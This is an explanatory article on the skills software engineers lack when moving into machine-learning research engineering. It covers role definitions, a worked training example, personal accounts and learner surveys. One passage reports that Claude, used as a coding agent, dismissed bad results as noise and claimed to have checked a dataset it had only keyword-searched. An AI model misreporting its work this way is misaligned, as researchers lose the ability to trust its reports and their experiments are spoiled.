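# Skill gaps software engineers face when moving into machine learning research engineering

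## What research engineers do, and the machine-learning basics they work with

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning a computer fits a large set of numbers to examples, and those numbers determine what the program does. A research engineer builds and runs machine-learning experiments and the systems they need. AI companies, government bodies and nonprofits hire for the job, and some of the people they hire have worked only on ordinary software. About half of the technical staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had no earlier machine-learning experience, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. The figure shows that the move is possible, but it covers only people the company hired and doesn't show how many others tried or what the successful ones found hard.

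### The work

When a researcher proposes a change to how a team trains its language model, a research engineer may turn the proposal, which may be a few equations in a paper, into code. The engineer may also start and monitor the training runs that compare the changed model with the unchanged one, and read the results. The comparison needs an evaluation, a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, and the engineer may have to write it because often no suitable one exists. Research engineers may also work on the systems that move data, divide the work among machines and restart it when a machine fails. On a small team, one engineer may do all of this.

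A machine-learning project can take more software engineering than machine-learning science, as OpenAI's 2017 project to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2 did. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described his early work on the project, none of which was machine learning. He packed the game into a container, a sealed bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. The game files totalled about 17 gigabytes, but the company's container store accepted pieces of at most five, so he wrote a program to split them. He then built a connection that let colleagues control the game from the programming language Python. His colleague Szymon Sidor estimated that the part outsiders would call machine-learning science took perhaps a few person-weeks. However, the project scaled up known algorithms,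 which favours engineering, and a team looking for new algorithms would presumably spend its time differently.

*From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, describes a similar proportion in commercial products, where the code that trains a model is small compared with the code that automates training, delivers the model to users and monitors it. It adds that teams can now get much of this surrounding code ready-made.

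AI safety research employs such engineers in at least three areas:

- Evaluations: METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, an advertisement from a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, describes running models on tasks, checking the results carefully and building software to make the next round faster and more informative.
- Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour: the sample projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* include a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of those numbers.
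- Safety training, which changes a model's behaviour by training it further: Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) gives preference to applicants who have trained large models, for instance on example answers or on people's ratings of answers.

### How organisations divide the roles

*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) uses public job descriptions, accounts of hiring interviews and company statements to rate nine skills by job title. It orders four titles from inventing methods to putting them into products: research scientist, research engineer, applied scientist (a title at Amazon and Microsoft for people who adapt research to products) and machine learning engineer. The table gives the ratings on seven of the skills for the three titles a software engineer is most likely to confuse.

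| Skill | Research scientist | Research engineer | Machine learning engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing new algorithms | primary | often | occasionally |
| Designing and analysing experiments | primary | with the team | in validation |
| Making code run faster | basic | extensive | extensive |
| Building data pipelines | often delegated | some | primary |
| Good software engineering practice | varies | primary | primary |
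| Publishing research | primary | sometimes as co-author | rare |
| Putting models into products | support | support | primary |

The remaining two skills are implementing models and training them across many machines. Piskala describes both as everyday work for a research engineer, who has to make sure that a new design will train on dozens of processors without crashing. An experienced software engineer already has the skills in the row on engineering practice and probably many of those in the row on speed. The unfamiliar work starts with the row on experiments. A machine learning engineer's job makes different demands. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of early-career job advertisements, found that employers ask these engineers to develop models, prepare their data, make them usable inside an application and check how they behave once in use.

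Piskala did not measure outcomes, concedes that job advertisements can be aspirational, and limits the claims to 2024–2025. Giving each job title a single rating also hides how much jobs with the same title vary. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, issued a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for its model-transparency team. In that team, scientists propose and design experiments and answer for the evidence, while engineers build the systems and tools that make the research fast. The institute requires only the scientists to have research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time. But its *Research Engineer* advertisement for the societal-impacts team, issued the same month, sought engineers who would help design experiments as well as run them. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*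 goes further and expects the engineer to contribute novel research, including new ways to measure risk. Someone moving from ordinary software would have much less to learn for the research engineer job in model transparency than for the one at Google DeepMind.

Several organisations have largely dropped the distinction between research engineers and research scientists. METR (2026) merged its applications for the two roles. Google DeepMind hires for its main safety team under a single title, "member of technical staff". It expects some people to lean towards engineering and others towards science, but warns that even the researchers must be fairly skilled engineers. It cares mostly about how productive applicants are with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic says that every paper it produces has engineers among its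 authors, often as first author.

Piskala's four titles leave out the infrastructure engineer, who keeps the machines, networks and deployment systems running. METR advertises this as a separate job. It requires at least eight years of professional cloud infrastructure work, covers systems that run many thousands of containers at once, and lists better-than-average knowledge of language models only as nice to have. Anthropic divides the work differently. Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* listing includes making the company's computing cluster more reliable in the research engineer's own work, while its *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* listing describes a software engineer who builds the applications and infrastructure researchers use to run experiments.

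80,000 Hours' career guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) separated engineering jobs on safety teams that needed no machine learning from those that needed experience implementing and debugging learning algorithms. This is still the practical boundary for software engineers. An engineer needs few new skills to take an infrastructure job of the kind METR advertises, but needs to understand what happens during training to implement and debug learning algorithms.

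### One step of training

The smallest useful model has a single weight, a number that training adjusts, and makes its prediction by multiplying the weight by the input. Let the weight be 2 and the input 3, so that the prediction is 6, and let the right answer, the target, be 9. Training needs one number for how wrong the model is. This number is the loss, and a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and target:

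loss = (6 − 9)² = 9

Next comes the gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this model it equals 2 × input × (prediction − target):

gradient = 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. The training program therefore moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient. The learning rate, which the engineer chooses, sets how far. At a learning rate of 0.01:

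new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

The prediction rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to 2.46², or about 6.05. Training repeats this step, many thousands of times for a large model.

Even a small learning rate can be too large. In this model each step multiplies the error by 1 − 18 × the learning rate, so a rate of 0.01 leaves 82% of the error after every step, and any rate above one ninth makes the error grow. At 0.12, the first step raises the weight to 4.16, the prediction overshoots to 12.48 and the loss climbs from 9 to about 12.1. If the rate is a sensible 0.01 but the programmer has typed a plus where the minus should be, the weight drops to 1.82 and the loss climbs to about 12.5. Anyone who watches only the loss would struggle to tell the poor setting from the bug. Here the predictions show the difference, since the first is far too high and the second is too low. A model with billions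 of weights is too complex for such a short calculation.

Models store their numbers in tensors, which are arrays with one or more dimensions. The shape of a tensor lists its length along each dimension. If a program handles 32 passages of text at once, cuts each into 128 pieces and represents each piece by 768 numbers, the tensor has the shape (32, 128, 768) and holds about 3.1 million numbers. Much of a research engineer's code only combines and rearranges tensors. Some mistakes in this code are silent bugs, which give wrong results without a crash or an error message. Rounding in the stored numbers can also cause problems.

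The 32 passages form a batch, the group of examples that the program processes before it changes the weights. The program usually averages their gradients. If the toy model gets a second example with input 1 and target 4, that example's gradient at weight 2 is −4, the average over both examples is −11, and the step moves the weight to 2.11 instead of 2.18. When many machines share a batch, they have to spend time exchanging gradients before each update. Piskala quotes the research engineer Akihiro Matsukawa as saying that the right answer is sometimes a better method of exchange, which is an ordinary computer science problem, and sometimes to update less often and correct for the difference mathematically. Matsukawa thinks the ability to weigh one against the other is what makes a research engineer valuable.

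Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the toy model takes the two examples one at a time, at the same learning rate, it ends at 2.2164 in one order and 2.2128 in the other. The difference is tiny after two steps, but a long run makes many such choices. A number called the seed fixes them, so runs that differ only in seed show how much the results vary by chance.

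Because training runs are long, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. An engineer can resume training from a checkpoint after a failure or test the model as it was at that point. Sidor recalled in the Y Combinator interview that, at the Dota tournament, the newest checkpoint was good enough to beat the next professional, but the previous day's was not.

### Specified and learned behaviour

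A function that sorts a list has one right answer for every list, and the programmer knows the rule before writing the code. A test compares the output with that answer, usually within seconds. Most good software engineering habits, such as making small changes and running automatic tests after each one, depend on getting such quick and definite results.

Nobody writes a complete specification for a trained model. As a result, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains, testers have no expected output to compare with for most inputs, which is usually called the oracle problem. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that the same input may give different outputs, because the model's answers are partly random or because somebody has retrained it, so "correct" often has to mean correct at a certain rate over many cases. *From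 Models to Systems* argues that mistakes are unavoidable because engineers fit a model to observations instead of building it to a specification, and that it may not even be clear what counts as a mistake.

Diagnosing a poor result is harder in research because nobody yet knows what the experiment should show. If a new training method scores two points below the old one, the idea may be bad, the code may contain a silent bug, the learning rate may suit the old method better, or the random seed may have been unlucky. Even if the code passes every test, an engineer can't tell from that which explanation is right.

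The Dota team ran into the problem during a tournament. Its experiments lasted up to two weeks, and it had to change one that was already running. Brockman told Y Combinator that the team read every character of the change because there was no time to start again. Two days later, the program was taking needless damage at the start of each game, and a strong player who tested it said it was broken. He attacked to prove it and lost five times before he worked out how to beat it. The program had learned to look weak to lure its opponent in. The team had feared a bug in its change, which would have looked the same from the outside. About three more hours of training removed the behavior.

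Planning changed too. Brockman said that progress on an ordinary system is the share of components already built. His team first set targets such as beating a particular player by a particular date, but it missed them and learned nothing it could act on. It then switched to listing what it would try by the following week.

The contrast has limits, because plenty of code around a model has an ordinary specification. A program that feeds in data should deliver each example as often as intended, and a restored checkpoint should match the saved one exactly. One way to test without an oracle is metamorphic testing, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* includes among the standard methods. The tester checks a relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For example, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative should give a review the same label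 when only the reviewer's name changes.

Evidence about which software engineering skills carry over to this work, and which skills are new, comes from personal accounts, surveys and interviews, studies of bugs, controlled experiments, reports from large systems and trials of AI coding tools. No known study has followed a representative group of engineers through the switch. The closest, *Turning Software Engineers into AI Engineers* (2020), describes a bachelor's programme and leaves working engineers to future work. Training programmes report on small, selected groups. For example, 27 people attended one course in person at ARENA, which prepares people for technical AI safety work, and six of them had spent more than a year as professional software engineers.

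## Accounts by software engineers who made the switch

Without a study of that kind, the closest evidence on the switch comes from engineers who wrote about making it, mostly on personal blogs. They describe how a difficulty arose and how they tried to overcome it in more detail than a survey can, but one person's account can't show how common that difficulty is.

### Eight months on one paper

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward such as points in a game, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The paper's method replaces the points with human judgement. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward predictor, learns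 from their choices, and the agent trains on the rewards this network predicts.

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018), a programmer who had done a few machine-learning projects, described his attempt to reproduce a paper as a side project. He planned for three months, which he thought pessimistic, and needed about eight. Other commitments explain part of the delay, but he also recorded his hours, and most of them went to debugging. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

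Rahtz's worst problem held him up for a couple of months. His program used the game images to train both the agent and the reward predictor, but he had forgotten to normalise, or rescale, the images for the predictor. Programmers normalise data because training generally goes better when a network's inputs average about 0 and have a typical spread of about 1. His code for normalising the rewards also had a bug.

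The one-weight model from the previous section shows why large inputs do harm. Its error grows when the learning rate exceeds 1 divided by the square of the input. That limit is one ninth for an input of 3 and one 40,000th for an unscaled pixel of brightness 200, so a rate that suits the small input is thousands of times too large for the pixel.

Nothing Rahtz was watching pointed to the cause. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine, and it took him a long time to think of examining the rewards themselves. The clue came almost by accident, when he began feeding the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames, and the results improved a lot. He was tempted to carry on, but he couldn't explain why the change mattered so much in such a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next sets everything that hasn't moved to zero, including the whole background,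 which made him suspect the scale of the inputs.

A stranger bug involved dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The reward predictor processes its two clips with two copies of the same network, so both copies should switch off the same parts, but his copies didn't. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same.

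The computing cost about $850, which horrified him. Part of it went on careless runs and part on long ones, since an agent needed up to ten hours to learn the video game Pong. A large part came from a problem he discovered near the end, while writing tests of the whole program. The easiest environment, in which a dot has to move to the centre of a square, would no longer train. He went back to the run that had originally worked and repeated it three times, and it succeeded only once. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but he learned from them that his one early success had proved very little. From then on he planned to run every idea with three seeds, at about $15 an idea for Pong.

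### Working with long waits

Rahtz had learned from ordinary programming to try things quickly. If a check takes 30 seconds, a programmer can make 30 of them in 15 minutes and will usually learn more than by thinking carefully for that long. When each run takes ten hours, the same habit allows one guess a night, and a week can pass without an answer. An hour of thought then makes each attempt only a tenth longer. Rahtz called his switch to experimenting little and thinking a lot a turning point in his productivity. He would list every explanation he could think of, judge how likely each was given everything he had seen, and start a run only when he knew which result would distinguish between them. At one point he went several days without starting a run.

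Thinking over such long stretches needs a written record, because the clue to today's failure may lie in a result from three weeks ago. He settled on a log in four parts:

- the specific output he was working on at the moment
- his thoughts as they came, including hypotheses and what to do next
- the runs in progress, each with the question it was meant to answer
- the results of finished runs, grouped by type of run

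He also tried to predict failures. Before launching a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined coming back the next day to a failed run, asked what had probably gone wrong, fixed that, and asked again. This took about five minutes. He thought it reduced the number of failures that felt stupid afterwards, but he gave no count.

His last change was to treat confusion as evidence. He argued that a programmer can leave ugly code in a prototype for later but should always follow up an unexpected observation. He learned this after ignoring a small, unexplained drop in the number of frames his program processed per second. For several months he missed the bug that caused it, which was in how the program's parallel threads worked together.

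To help engineers follow up oddities, Rahtz advised recording as many measurements as possible in every run, such as how long each batch takes, how much memory each component uses and how fast a queue empties. For reinforcement learning he singled out the agent's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, which he found much more sensitive than the score. An agent that picks among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always picks the same action has 0. Entropy that never falls suggests that the agent is learning nothing, while entropy that collapses early suggests that it has stopped exploring.

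How long an engineer has to wait depends partly on money. Rahtz worked on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* for eight months with rationed runs. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* describes a very different situation in early 2026 at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The writer had never used a GPU (the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training) and at first planned each day so that experiments could run during eight hours of sleep. The writer then noticed that 32 GPUs for half an hour cost the same as two for eight hours, and switched. MATS allowed each participant $1,000 of computing a week, and a few who worked on reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Using more GPUs for less time only works for a batch of separate short runs. Ten hours of Pong training can't be cut into twenty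 pieces and run side by side, because each step builds on the one before.

The same writer regretted not keeping a log of mistakes, after repeating some of them when setting up experiments and having to rerun experiments that were otherwise sound. George, in *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, recommends keeping a log detailed enough to make sense months later, and goes back to old entries about once a week. George worked as a software engineer at start-ups and now leads research on language models at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation.

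### Brockman's two attempts

Greg Brockman had wanted to learn machine learning since OpenAI began, but he made little progress in three years, partly because the company always needed his software skills and he kept putting it off. His engineering for OpenAI's Dota team went well, but he wrote in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* (2019) that he had felt half blind during it. He saw every problem as a software problem, and sometimes worked on a hard one that his colleagues could have avoided by changing the machine learning slightly. His first machine-learning project failed partly because of poor records.

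In July 2017 he tried behavioural cloning, which trains a network to imitate recordings of people, in this case playing Dota. He was often unsure which version of the code an experiment had used, and when he needed to compare a result with last week's, he found he hadn't stored the earlier one properly. He also kept discovering small bugs that had been corrupting his results. Colleagues told him kindly that behavioural cloning from human data was hard, and he replied that his failure was probably due more to him than to the problem. The team used his network for a while as the starting point for one manoeuvre, until a colleague got better results without it, and he never tried machine learning on Dota again.

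Rahtz was an experienced engineer, but he lost track of his code when running experiments. He described how a programmer starts some runs, edits the code, starts another, and later can't tell which version produced which result. Software engineers use version control routinely, but it stores code, and an experiment also has settings, data and results. Rahtz paid extra for a cloud service that saved the code, command and output of every run.

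Clemens Winter, who had worked mainly on distributed systems, built his own system for running experiments while training an agent to play the strategy game CodeCraft. He explains in *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* that each job file names an exact version of the code and the settings to use. A short script waits for a free GPU, copies that version into a new folder and runs it there, so later edits can't affect it. One file can request a whole set of experiments. If it lists two values for each of two settings and asks for four repeats of the standard configuration, the script starts eight runs. An engineer who has built deployment systems could use those skills to write this in a day or two, provided they see the need for it in time.

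Brockman's second attempt began in November 2018, when the Dota project needed him less and he took three months to study. He decided to build a chatbot. He worked through the language parts of OpenAI's training curriculum, trained two kinds of language model, and read papers line by line. Progress was slow, but this time he expected that.

The step Brockman remembered best was changing someone else's model. He had trained GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, further on conversations and added simple code to generate replies, but generation became painfully slow as the replies grew longer. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and simple code reprocesses the whole text for each new piece. Writing 100 pieces this way means processing 1 + 2 + ... + 100, or 5,050 pieces. Caching, which keeps the intermediate results, reduces that to 100. Adding the cache meant changing every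 part of the model, which Brockman had been too timid to do on Dota. He threw away several versions that had become too complicated to hold in his head. After a few days it worked, and he understood how the whole model fitted together.

He concluded that his main obstacle had been his unwillingness to be a beginner again, and that most good programmers who know or will learn the mathematics can make the same move. His first attempt may also have failed for a simpler reason. He made it during a demanding project, without preparation or a way to record experiments, whereas the second began with three months of protected time. He also had unusual support, because OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers behind the Dota program, agreed to advise him once he had finished studying. His essay closes by inviting engineers to apply to OpenAI, so he had some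 reason to be encouraging.

### Faults that tests miss

Winter found that many core software skills carried over well, and he attributed most of the differences to how extremely hard it is to find bugs in machine-learning code. In conventional software, at least in theory, a programmer can test each module alone, and most bugs cause an obvious failure that can be narrowed down with successive checks. In his project, a bug usually passed unnoticed through all the later calculations and made the play slightly worse.

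The agent's play sometimes hinted at the bug. One agent controlled a unit that gathered resources well until it built its first new unit, after which it moved at random. The program had been shuffling the units' positions at every time step, which made no difference while there was only one. Another bug took him more than a month to find. He had left one input unnormalised, and it occasionally grew large enough to disrupt training, as Rahtz's pixels may have done. Many different mathematical errors could have produced the same symptoms. He wrote that often the best he could do was read all the code dozens of times, and he joked that test-driven development was no help.

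The joke exaggerates a little. A test that places two units on the map and checks the order of their positions would catch the shuffling, and a check on the average and spread of each input would catch the unnormalised input. Both are easy to write for someone who knows what to look for, but newcomers don't. A program can therefore pass its tests and still not work. Winter relied on regular experiments. He noted that most changes to a machine-learning system bring no improvement but any of them can introduce a bug, so the code gradually gets worse without frequent measurement. He compared new results with a baseline, the result of an earlier or simpler method. When a new version did worse, he could run the old code again to find out whether he had broken something or the baseline had been lucky.

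He also advised starting with a trivially simple version of the task and making it harder step by step, so that a failure has fewer possible causes. Even so, late in the project he changed the balance between two parts of the loss, and the agent then needed only a third or a quarter as much experience to learn. He had used poor settings for most of two years without seeing anything he recognised as an error.

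Daniel Ziegler, a case study in 80,000 Hours' 2018 guide, debugged in much the same way before joining OpenAI's safety team. According to 80,000 Hours, once an algorithm partly worked, he looked for remaining bugs by rereading the code and checking measurements such as entropy, rather than just adjusting the settings. To match the performance of OpenAI's published versions, he had to study their small details, including how they normalised observations.

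Normalisation troubled Rahtz, Winter and Ziegler, who were all working on reinforcement learning, where training is particularly unstable and programmers often prepare the inputs by hand. It may cause less trouble in language-model research, where a newcomer usually starts from a model that somebody else has already trained. Related problems do occur elsewhere. In *My Path to Machine Learning* (2017), Brian, a former back-end engineer at the software company HubSpot, describes training a network to play the board game Go. He needed help from other programmers with the choice of starting weights and with numerical instability, in which rounding errors or extreme values grow until they spoil a computation.

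Coding agents are a newer source of hidden faults. The MATS participant used Claude for all coding in early 2026 and found it very good at producing working code quickly, but *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* also lists ways it spoiled experiments. When asked to set up a blind review, in which a second model must guess what behaviour a set of examples displays, Claude often put the behaviour's name in the file name. It also dismissed bad results as noise, and reported that it had checked a dataset when it had only searched for a few likely words. The participant tried supervising four serious experiments at once, found critical logical flaws in all of them, and went back to two. Newer models may do better, but this account suggests that the engineer's effort had moved from writing code to noticing when an experiment didn't test what it was supposed to, which is no easier for a beginner.

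### Engineering skill and research skill

After eight months, Rahtz judged that his engineering had improved a lot. He recognised common mistakes, worked more methodically and understood how to spread training over several machines. His research ability, which he had set out to improve, had hardly changed. He now thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that are both interesting and concrete enough to carry out, which takes a large stock of concepts and good taste. Someone else had already made those choices for him when they wrote the paper.

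Jay's experience, described in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, was similar but more painful. Jay had been a software engineer for three to four years, with little or no machine learning experience, before receiving a grant to study it. Jay then joined MATS (then called SERI MATS) and spent a lot of time there on mathematics, which in hindsight was counterproductive. Jay moved on to interpretability and did well on the exercises, since many of them were really engineering. Jay then began a two-week research sprint with a partner who already had an idea and did most of the work. After a week they split up to continue separately, and Jay gave up within days, having no idea what to do next.

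By then Jay had accepted six months' funding for another interpretability project, with the researcher Joseph Bloom. A division of labour rescued the project. Bloom kept a list of engineering tasks he wanted done but hadn't got round to, and Jay did them. Jay justified this with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose Bloom can do five units of research or two of engineering in a day, and Jay can do one of either. If the project needs two units of engineering, Bloom gives up five units of research by doing them himself. Jay needs two days to do them but gives up only two units of research. The project therefore gains three units of research when Jay does the engineering, even though Bloom is better at both kinds of work. Jay later applied for jobs in evaluations, and the British government's AI task force, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, offered Jay one.

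Jay got into AI safety despite weak research skills, but they limited which jobs were suitable. In a research engineering job that required proposing experiments, Jay would have had the same trouble as in the sprint.

Some of what a researcher needs is hard to learn alone. The MATS participant would have wasted time on two good ideas if other participants had not mentioned over dinner that somebody was already working on them. The participant's mentors spent about five of the programme's twelve weeks helping the team find a project worth doing, and the team sometimes learned in weekly meetings that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Finding that out within a week is painful, but a person studying alone might not find out for months. George similarly says that an experienced colleague can correct a newcomer's bad rule of thumb only if the newcomer explains the reasoning aloud, including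 the embarrassing parts.

### How long the switch took

The times vary so much that an average would be meaningless.

| Who | Earlier work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | Software engineering, part of a doctorate | Six weeks full time | OpenAI's safety team |
| Brian | Back-end engineering | About ten months, including the job search | Machine-learning engineer at Verily, a sister company of Google |
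| Brockman | Software engineering at Stripe and OpenAI | Three years with little progress, then nine months | Machine-learning project at OpenAI |
| Jay | Software engineering | More than a year | British government's AI task force |

Ziegler's background and the help he received make his six weeks of study less surprising. 80,000 Hours describes him as having strong engineering skills and only basic knowledge of machine learning in January 2018, but he had also left a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford. Dario Amodei, who then led the team he wanted to join, advised him on what to study, and a housemate studied with him. They read 20 to 30 papers and spent between two and ten days on each algorithm. At 40 hours a week, six weeks is about 240 hours, slightly above the guide's minimum of 200.

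OpenAI didn't answer Brian's application until he wrote to Brockman, whom he knew from the Chemistry Olympiad at school. OpenAI then invited him for a week, and he met many leading researchers there and realised how much he still had to learn.

People whose switch failed have less reason to write about it, and few do. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* is an exception, by a senior software developer who planned six months for the move in 2022 and hadn't completed it when the account was written. The developer blamed too much theory and an unstable income. Jay published partly to correct the impression that successful accounts give, and had a rule to leave the field after failing to find a job in it and failing twice to get funding. Nobody knows how many people reached a similar limit and returned to ordinary software work without writing about it. Because these failures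 often go unreported, success stories like Brockman's can't test his opinion that most good programmers can succeed, though it may be right.

*Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (Bye, 2019) records advice from Carey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who also coached people who wanted to enter the field. In 2019, he thought that someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance of getting a research engineer job at a top industry lab, though he gave no figures. He advised people to consider that research engineering might not work out if they could not get an internship, a reasonably good machine-learning job or a place on one of the world's 50 best master's programmes. He also warned against leaving a job unless it would be easy to find another.

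### Mathematics, courses and reproducing papers

Three of the writers tried to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*. Brian spent more time on it than on anything else in his revision and still felt underprepared. A standard deep learning textbook covered all of it in 22 pages and then moved on to things he had never seen. His main advice to others was not to shy away from the mathematics. Jay found that the book explained some ideas very well but was far more rigorous than the work required. Julian writes in *Teaching myself* (2025) that he never finished it. He had planned to read it, along with an equally demanding calculus book, before and after his full-time job at the software company Palantir. He later judged the plan too theoretical, with too few problems to solve, and replaced its deadlines with a number of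 hours per week. By June 2026 he was working in a reinforcement-learning lab at New York University and had begun a research internship at Nvidia.

The jobs they wanted explain much of the disagreement. Brian compared himself with OpenAI researchers, nearly all of whom had doctorates, while Jay ended up in work that relied on engineering. Ziegler, who got the research engineer job he wanted, wished he had spent "a little more time" on mathematical fundamentals. Brockman thought a solid grasp of linear algebra and probability was enough to start with. None of them suggests that an engineer can do without linear algebra and probability, or shows that a research engineer needs to study them as a mathematician would.

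George is the most sceptical of courses, and thinks three to six months of nothing but study is usually inefficient, because a newcomer who does a small research project learns what to study and also has something to show an employer. George has a doctorate in mathematics, which may make this view easier to hold. Brockman did study for three months, but only the parts of the curriculum he needed for his chatbot, so his approach is closer to George's than it first appears. Carey would rather an engineer spent six months reproducing papers than studying mathematics, and suggested a master's degree to those who could afford it and hadn't managed to get an internship.

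Carey's first step was to reproduce a paper from a safety workshop, which he said normally takes a beginner one to six weeks of full-time work. He advised anyone who needs much longer to build up the underlying skills first. Rahtz's eight months aren't directly comparable because he worked part-time. He had also picked a difficult paper, in which an agent and a reward predictor had to work together. He later advised choosing papers with few interacting parts, and using an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm when it is only one component of a larger system. Otherwise, when the system fails, nobody can tell which part contains the bug. Ziegler, commenting on Carey's plan, suggested also implementing rough versions of several papers without trying to match their published performance.

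These recommendations conflict less once the purpose of the project is clear. A reproduction has a known result, so it is good practice in finding out why a program falls short of it, but it gives almost no practice in choosing a question. Carey considered reproductions useful on a CV but of little interest otherwise. Rahtz proposed that someone who wants to improve at both debugging and choosing questions find an interesting paper with clean code and try to extend it.

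## Surveys and interviews with learners, employers and training programmes

Surveys and interviews show roughly how many people face each difficulty. They also reach people who seldom write about the switch, such as hiring managers and beginners who may never finish it.

### What learners find hard

*Software Developers Learning Machine Learning* (Cai and Guo) analyses 645 responses to a questionnaire on the website of TensorFlow.js, a library for building neural networks that run in a web browser. The site linked to the questionnaire for two months in the summer of 2018. About two-thirds of the responses came from developers, most often web developers. Most respondents could program well but had little or no experience with neural networks, so they resemble software engineers who are just starting to move into machine learning research engineering.

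Only 232 people described what had made machine learning hard to learn. Cai and Guo sorted their answers into overlapping categories. Concepts or mathematics came up in 42% of answers, and 25% named mathematics specifically, such as statistics, calculus or linear algebra. The need for material connecting theory with working code came up in 21%, trouble with implementation in 21%, and trouble getting started in 20%. Just 4%, or about nine people, mentioned difficulty with training and testing models, the stage at which Rahtz and Winter lost months.

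*Why is Developing Machine Learning Applications Challenging?* (Alshangiti, Liu and colleagues, 2019) classified 684 questions posted on the programming site Stack Overflow by 50 people who had each asked at least ten about machine learning. Someone who knew the software libraries could answer 66% of the questions, while 31% required an understanding of machine-learning concepts and 3% required both. Topics closer to ordinary software work than to mathematics, including installing libraries, setting up hardware and saving trained models, were among those that most often went without an accepted answer.

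However, the site attracts such questions because it exists for programming problems, and people confused about statistics have reason to ask elsewhere. People also have to know that something is wrong before they can ask about it. An error message is easy to paste into a question, but a silent bug produces no message and may go unnoticed.

People who ask about code may also misunderstand the theory. One person wanted to use principal component analysis to pick the five most important of 15 features, or input variables, but the method builds new features, each a weighted combination of the originals. Alshangiti and colleagues suspected that many developers start building before they understand the concepts. If so, gaps in theory would lead to many questions about libraries.

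In a larger sample of nearly 87,000 machine-learning questions, the typical wait for an accepted answer was 230 minutes, against 19 for web development. An engineer used to finding answers within minutes would notice the difference. Alshangiti and colleagues found fewer experts among the people active on machine learning, so the delay partly reflects how few people could help, not only how hard the questions were.

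*There's no way to keep up!* (Chaudhury, Guo and Chilana, 2022) reports hour-long interviews with 22 people who were teaching themselves machine learning, half of whom had computing degrees. They struggled most with judging their own progress. Results came long after they had written the code, and a model could perform poorly even when the code was correct, so they had no equivalent of loading a web page to see whether it works. Eighteen of the 22 rarely thought about how they were learning or what wasn't working.

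### Why beginners blame the mathematics

People who have trained their own models complain mostly about debugging. Beginners may name mathematics as their difficulty because they meet it first. A tutorial shows equations from the first page, but its code already works, and its author has chosen data and settings that make the model train. Cai and Guo found that only 11% of those who explained their interest needed machine learning for a current job or hobby, so many respondents had probably never had to make a failing model work.

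The two complaints may also describe the same gap. A doctor interviewed by Chaudhury and colleagues finished course exercises by copying formulas into code, but couldn't reason about the output because she didn't know where the formulas came from. She might call that a mathematics problem, while an experienced engineer might call it a debugging problem. In the one-weight model from the first section, large inputs could make the error grow. Someone who doesn't know this may search the code for a typing error when the loss climbs, instead of checking the size of the inputs. The algebra is school-level, but it is hard to think of it at the right moment. Rahtz needed no advanced mathematics to rescale his images, but it took him a couple of months to suspect that they were the problem.

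Cai and Guo believed that experts also work by trial and error and rules of thumb, though their survey didn't measure this, so they were surprised that so many people blamed their difficulties on a lack of theory. They wanted teaching materials to present experimentation as a normal part of the work, so that a beginner whose model fails doesn't conclude that only a mathematician could have succeeded.

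The survey gives slight evidence that concerns change with experience, since requests for practical improvements such as faster computation came mainly from the more experienced minority. A proper test would follow the same learners from their first tutorial to their first research project, which none of these studies did. The timing explanation is still the most convincing, and it implies that the 42% is better evidence of what discourages beginners than of what research engineers will spend their time on.

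### What employers said they lacked

In 2021 an engineer at Anthropic wrote that a shortage of excellent engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Safety researchers had begun to run experiments on real language models, with software hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines long. The engineer suggested that readers ask themselves whether, with a few weeks' work, they could write a pull request (a proposed code change) that added a feature or fixed a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. Anyone who could do that for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, could probably do it for Anthropic's own code.

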